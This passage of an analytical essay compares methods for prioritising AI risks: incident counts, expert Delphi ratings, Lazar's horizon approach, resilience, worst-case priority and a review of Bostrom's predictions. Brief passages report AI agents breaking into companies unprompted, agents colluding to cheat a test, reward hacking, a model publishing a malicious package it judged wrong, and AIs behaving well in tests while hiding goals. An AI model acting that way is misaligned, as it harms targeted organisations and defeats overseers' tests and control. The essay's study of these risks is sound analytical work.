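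The number of agent incidents counted depends heavily on disclosure. Atherton's group for agents and cybersecurity had 11 new entries in three months. That September, Axios reported that AI developers had recorded at least tens of thousands of incidents involving agents, most of them not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies (Marcus, 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*). Neither number is wrong, because the first counts events that journalists wrote about, while the second includes events that companies found in their own records. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 attacks by people using AI since January 2023, 177 of them from 2026, but only 57 of the 289 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

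A planner who ranked AI risks in 2018 by counting incident reports would have been badly prepared for 2025. According to an AI Incident Database analysis, algorithmic bias, robots and self-driving cars featured prominently in reports from 2015 to 2018. Practitioner writers listed much the same subjects, which suggests that they and the journalists were watching the same few products. Coverage of robots then fell sharply. Booth reports that deepfake videos have accounted for more incidents since 2023 than self-driving cars, face recognition and content moderation combined. Of the 346 incidents logged in 2025, 179 involved deepfakes (TechRound, 2026).

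Trends in the incident count would have been more useful than the totals. MIT finds that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. A bank that tracked this share could have anticipated the problem while the numbers were still small. Deeptrace's 2019 survey similarly showed who deepfakes were already hurting.

### Asking experts

Experts can consider harms that have not happened yet. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 of them in late 2025 to rate 24 risks, which came from the AI Risk Repository. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This panel went through three rounds. For each risk in their own field, the experts spread their probability over five levels of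 harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period from 2025 to 2030. These five risks had the highest average severity if companies and governments carried on as before:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average chance of catastrophe (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5 | 16.9 to 26.4 |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6 | 12.0 to 21.6 |
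| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0 | 15.1 to 27.5 |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0 | 12.1 to 24.8 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8 | 8.9 to 18.1 |

The five severity scores lie within 0.05 points of one another and their intervals overlap, so their order means almost nothing. The intervals show only the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual answers must have varied more widely. The risks themselves also overlap. A race between developers does harm mainly by making the other risks worse, and an AI system that helps somebody build a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

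The 21 percent chance of catastrophe covers much more than mass death. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold. American regulators value preventing one death at over $10 million, and by that standard a million deaths would be about a hundred times worse than that threshold. Two experts could therefore give the same probability while imagining very different events.

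The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures into the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the events are probably linked. The experts also rated the risks in a scenario where companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. In that scenario, the figure for competitive dynamics fell by about 10 points to 7 percent, dangerous capabilities and weapons each fell to 12 percent, and concentration of power fell to 11 percent. The panel still put environmental harm at 12 percent and inequality and unemployment at 11 percent. Each expert had to imagine what the efforts would be, so this comparison is rough.

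The experts, whatever their field, agreed little on which three risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of all the experts, followed by concentration of power at 23.5 percent. Picking three of the 24 risks at random would have given each about 12.5 percent. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity.

Overreliance also shows why one general ranking can't serve everybody. The experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance, discrimination and loss of privacy, and considered finance particularly exposed to fraud and security flaws. A hospital can train its doctors to check a system's advice, but it can do little about a race between AI developers. The experts placed most of the responsibility for reducing AI risks on governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, and considered users and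 the public the most vulnerable.

Earlier groups of experts had mixed results. University College London's 2019 workshop rightly put fake audio and video at the top of its list of AI crimes, but had no category for sexual images. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 expected advances in mathematics decades later than they came. Delphi rounds can clear up misunderstandings, and they stop the most senior person from dominating, but they can't correct a mistake that nearly all the experts share or add a risk missing from the list. Still, the 24 risks cover far more ground than the ten that McKinsey offered managers in 2020.

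### Extending present systems

Seth Lazar, the philosopher who credits early warnings with limiting biased AI, proposed a way to think about AI's future in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. He starts from the "technological horizon", the futures that people can understand reasonably well from present AI systems and institutions. Within it, he asks what new abilities plausible extensions of today's systems might have, and which features would make particular harms or benefits more likely. He wants to find places where people can intervene, so he does not try to predict how everything will turn out.

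Lazar's main example is agents, which carry out long tasks for their users. They will enter an economy in which a few large platforms already have a lot of power, and he expects this to concentrate power further, although laws or different designs could prevent it. He thinks looking ahead is most worthwhile when a technology is advancing quickly, new research can soon reach the public, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people can influence them.

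He blames many failed forecasts on technological determinism, the assumption that a technology's properties determine its effects on society. Examples include claims that synthetic content alone would destroy democratic institutions, that recommendation software would inevitably trap people in "filter bubbles", and that targeted advertising would turn them into puppets. Deepfakes of politicians fit this pattern, because the technology became as good as people had feared but has so far affected elections less than they feared.

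In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues used a method close to Lazar's, taking existing language models and asking how each could do harm. This worked well for chatbots, and their report described many chatbot faults almost a year before ChatGPT's release. They left out abilities that seemed several years away, which was reasonable at the time, but agents were in wide use about four years later.

It is hard to decide which systems are on the horizon. By Lazar's own account, many people in mid-2022 still thought that real competence with language would require human-level AI. In 2019, someone who looked at GPT-2 could have predicted chatbots that write convincing nonsense, while a consultant who looked at credit scores could have reasoned carefully and predicted only better credit scores. The method therefore works best for people who know the newest systems, and few of the people writing risk lists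 for companies in 2019 knew them.

Lazar's approach also identifies hazards without showing how much weight to give each. A law firm using it in 2021 would have had reason to think about invented cases, but no guidance on whether to spend its money on that risk or on phishing.

### Preparing for trouble in general

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate such weights well enough to base policy on them. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy over decades because organisations adapt slowly. They favour resilience, meaning measures that limit harm and help people recover whichever predictions come true. For example, they would build defences against phishing into email services and browsers, because an AI model often can't distinguish a scammer's request for a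 persuasive email from an honest one. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because one failure could then affect everybody.

In the OECD blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé similarly suggest that governments should reduce weaknesses in society, keep harm from spreading and preserve the ability to change course as they learn more.

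Much of the harm since 2015 supports this view. A different password for each device would have stopped Mirai, and looking up every citation would have kept Steven Schwartz out of trouble. The Dutch parents wrongly accused of benefit fraud needed an official with the time and authority to correct mistakes, whether made by a model or a person. None of these precautions required a good forecast of AI. The European bank that McKinsey described in 2019 had fallback plans for models that drifted. Such plans would have been useful a year later, when the pandemic upset sales forecasts.

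Resilience takes time to build, however, and the case for relying on it depends partly on how slowly AI spreads. Régis and colleagues cite OECD figures that give some evidence of both slow and fast adoption. The share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025, so most firms still did not use it, but a third of individuals had used generative AI in 2025. Lazar argues that AI can spread faster than earlier technologies because companies can deliver a new model to billions of people through an ordinary software update. The break-ins of 2026 happened while developers were testing their models, so slow adoption by customers did not protect the affected companies.

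Some harms also can't be undone. Backups can restore a hospital's records after an attack, but not a patient who died during it. And a government that decides to invest in resilience still has to choose between backups for hospitals and trained staff for suicide helplines. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this choice is easier than the original one, because many precautions work against several threats at once, including threats unrelated to AI. A tested backup, for example, also helps after a fire. That makes resilience a good place to start spending, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on it.

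### Putting the worst harms first

People who give priority to severe but unobserved harms argue that, for some risks, humanity might not survive the first incident. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that humanity cannot manage threats to its existence by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. On this view, the absence of past cases is not reassuring, because people could only be here to look for them if none had happened. Precautions may also take years to develop, so work on them has to begin before the evidence is complete. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

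Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI abilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. If governments act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no particular policy. The 2026 edition covers only risks from the most advanced AI and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition covered. The narrower scope reflects a division of labour with other bodies, including a United Nations panel, rather than a judgement that those harms matter less.

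The record does give an example of companies acting on thin evidence. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. They did not wait for proof that anyone had tried. If the models turn out to be little use for that purpose, the downside will have been some engineering work and some refused questions from honest biologists.

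Opponents of such reasoning object that anybody can imagine a harm so large that even a tiny probability makes it outweigh every documented one, and that a government that always accepted this argument would have nothing left for people whom AI is hurting now. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues made a version of this complaint. Defenders reply that the probabilities are not tiny, and that they want more research and better safeguards, which cost little compared with the industry's budget. This reply succeeds only if there are reasonable grounds for the probabilities.

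The record gives this approach some support. Most ethics guidelines of 2015–2020 ignored loss of control, and Hagendorff thought this could be justified because human-level AI was speculative. Six years later, AI agents were breaking into companies that nobody had told them to attack. The damage was modest, so these cases don't confirm predictions of catastrophe. But anyone who had worked on controlling agents before there was evidence of harm would have been well prepared.

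### Three risks and one uncertain probability

An invented example shows how far the choice of method can change the ranking. Suppose that an official has to rank three risks for a country:

| Risk | Cases last year | Loss per case | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with copied voices | 20,000 | $5,000 | $100 million |
| Injuries from false medical advice | 500 | $60,000 | $30 million |
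| An attack by AI agents that shuts down the power grid | 0 | $50 billion | $50 billion × *p* |

Here *p* is the chance of such an attack in any one year. By number of cases, fraud comes first, medical advice second and the attack last. By expected loss, the ranking depends entirely on *p*:

| *p* | Expected loss from the attack | Ranking by expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 million | Attack, fraud, medical advice |
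| 0.1% | $50 million | Fraud, attack, medical advice |
| 0.01% | $5 million | Fraud, medical advice, attack |

The attack ranks above fraud when *p* exceeds 0.2 percent, or one attack in 500 years. Experience is almost no help in deciding whether the true figure is above or below that. If *p* were 1 percent, the chance of ten years without an attack would be 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent. If *p* were 0.01 percent, it would be 99.9 percent. The official should therefore expect a quiet decade in either case.

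Real estimates vary about as much. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly, in one case with a threshold of 800 million deaths. The tournaments' forecasts for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. They concern a different event and a longer period than the official's *p*, but a range that wide in *p* would be enough to move the attack from last place to first.

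The official should also ask what the money would achieve, because the largest risk is not always the one to address first. Suppose that $10 million could either prevent 40 percent of the fraud, saving $40 million a year, or reduce the chance of the attack by a tenth. The second option saves more only if *p* is above 0.8 percent. At 0.5 percent, the attack would be by far the larger risk, with an expected loss of $250 million, but spending the money on fraud would still prevent more harm ($40 million against $25 million).

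Expected loss also doesn't account for how easily a country can absorb a loss. A country can absorb $100 million of fraud every year, but a single loss of $50 billion could cause a recession and deaths, which the figure doesn't include. An official who gives extra weight to losses that the country could not easily absorb would rank the attack first at a lower *p*. How much lower is a question of values that more data about attacks would not settle.

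### Lists that follow products

People who draw lessons from the misses of 2015–2020 most often argue that risk lists follow the products already on sale. Writers in those years worried about scoring systems, self-driving cars and smart devices because companies were buying or testing them. McKinsey also added new risks to its survey only after the products that posed them were in use. If this is still happening, today's lists give too much space to chatbots and agents and too little to whatever comes next.

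That habit is easier to defend than it looks. A bank in 2019 had credit models and no chatbots, so its staff could immediately use a list of credit model faults, many of which turned out to be real. Basing the list on existing products becomes a serious mistake when a new product can reach staff faster than the bank can revise the list and train them, as happened with ChatGPT. Staying close to existing products is therefore reasonable for a bank that reviews its list every few months, but not for a legislature that revises a law once in ten years.

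Amodei and colleagues described faults in how systems learn rather than problems with the products of the time, and those faults later appeared in coding agents that did not exist in 2016. General accounts of how a system can go wrong seem to stay useful longer than lists of what is going wrong in current products. But Amodei and colleagues did not indicate when the faults would matter or which would do the most damage.

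Past lists missed important harms, so today's very probably will too. Today's lists are much longer, so a future harm is less likely to be missing from them, but it can still be ranked so low that nobody prepares for it. For example, few of the documents in the AI Risk Repository covered risks from several AI systems interacting, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents worked together to cheat in a test.

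But officials can't tell from this argument what to change. They may know that something is missing without knowing what it is, and they would be foolish to move money from helping fraud victims to an unnamed danger. Writers also overstated some risks while missing others. They gave too much attention to whom a car should hit, and expected job losses and election deepfakes to have larger effects than they have had so far, so simply adding more alarming items would not have made the old lists more accurate. A better response to likely omissions is to keep part of the budget unspent and decide in advance who can release it when a new kind of incident appears.

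### Bostrom's record

Some people draw a different lesson, that long-range thinkers foresaw more than practitioners did. They usually cite the book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which Bostrom argued that an AI far more capable than people could pursue a badly chosen goal with disastrous results. An AI told to make people smile, for instance, might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. It might well understand that nobody wanted this, but its goal would be the smiles, not what its designers had meant.

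Reward hacking is a small version of this problem, and developers now deal with it routinely. Bostrom's point about understanding has also held up well. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious package on the real PyPI would be wrong, and later published it anyway. The match isn't exact, because the model had persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, whereas Bostrom's machine doesn't care. Bostrom also warned that an AI might behave well during tests so that people would release it. Models can now often recognise a test, which such a plan would require, but recognising a test is a long way from carrying out the plan.

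Other predictions in the book have held up less well. Bostrom wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, less than two years after the book came out. Bostrom also reported surveys in which experts saw an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, and he thought the experts had put too little weight on later dates. It is not yet 2040, but progress since the book came out suggests that he was adjusting their estimates in the wrong direction. He also did not foresee that the most general systems of the next decade would come from training models to predict text.

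A hospital manager or lawyer who read *Superintelligence* in 2014 would have learned nothing about biased health scores or invented legal cases. It is a little unfair to criticise Bostrom for this, since he said he was writing about superintelligence. But that subject also limits the praise he can get, because most of his predictions concern machines that nobody has built and can't be checked yet.

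Another objection is that people picked Bostrom as the example in hindsight. Long-range writers in the early 2000s warned just as seriously about self-replicating nanomachines, which have not appeared, and few people now cite those writers as models of foresight. A fair comparison would include all the long-range warnings of a period, just as a fair test of practitioner writing has to include the robots and the driverless car dilemmas. Lazar also objects that much long-range writing treats disaster as the result of the technology alone, whatever society does. This applies less to Bostrom than to some later writers, because he spent several chapters on what people could do to change the outcome.

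In one passage of the book, Bostrom imagines years in which driverless vehicles and military drones have occasional accidents. Investigators find that the software made poor judgements, better software makes the accidents rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. That conclusion is sound until a system becomes capable enough to hide its goals, and by then people can cite a long record of falling accident rates. MIT's figures show that weak or unreliable systems accounted for a shrinking share of reported incidents between 2021 and 2025. This fits the early part of Bostrom's scenario, but a large increase in deepfake reports would also have reduced that share, even if no system was hiding its goals.
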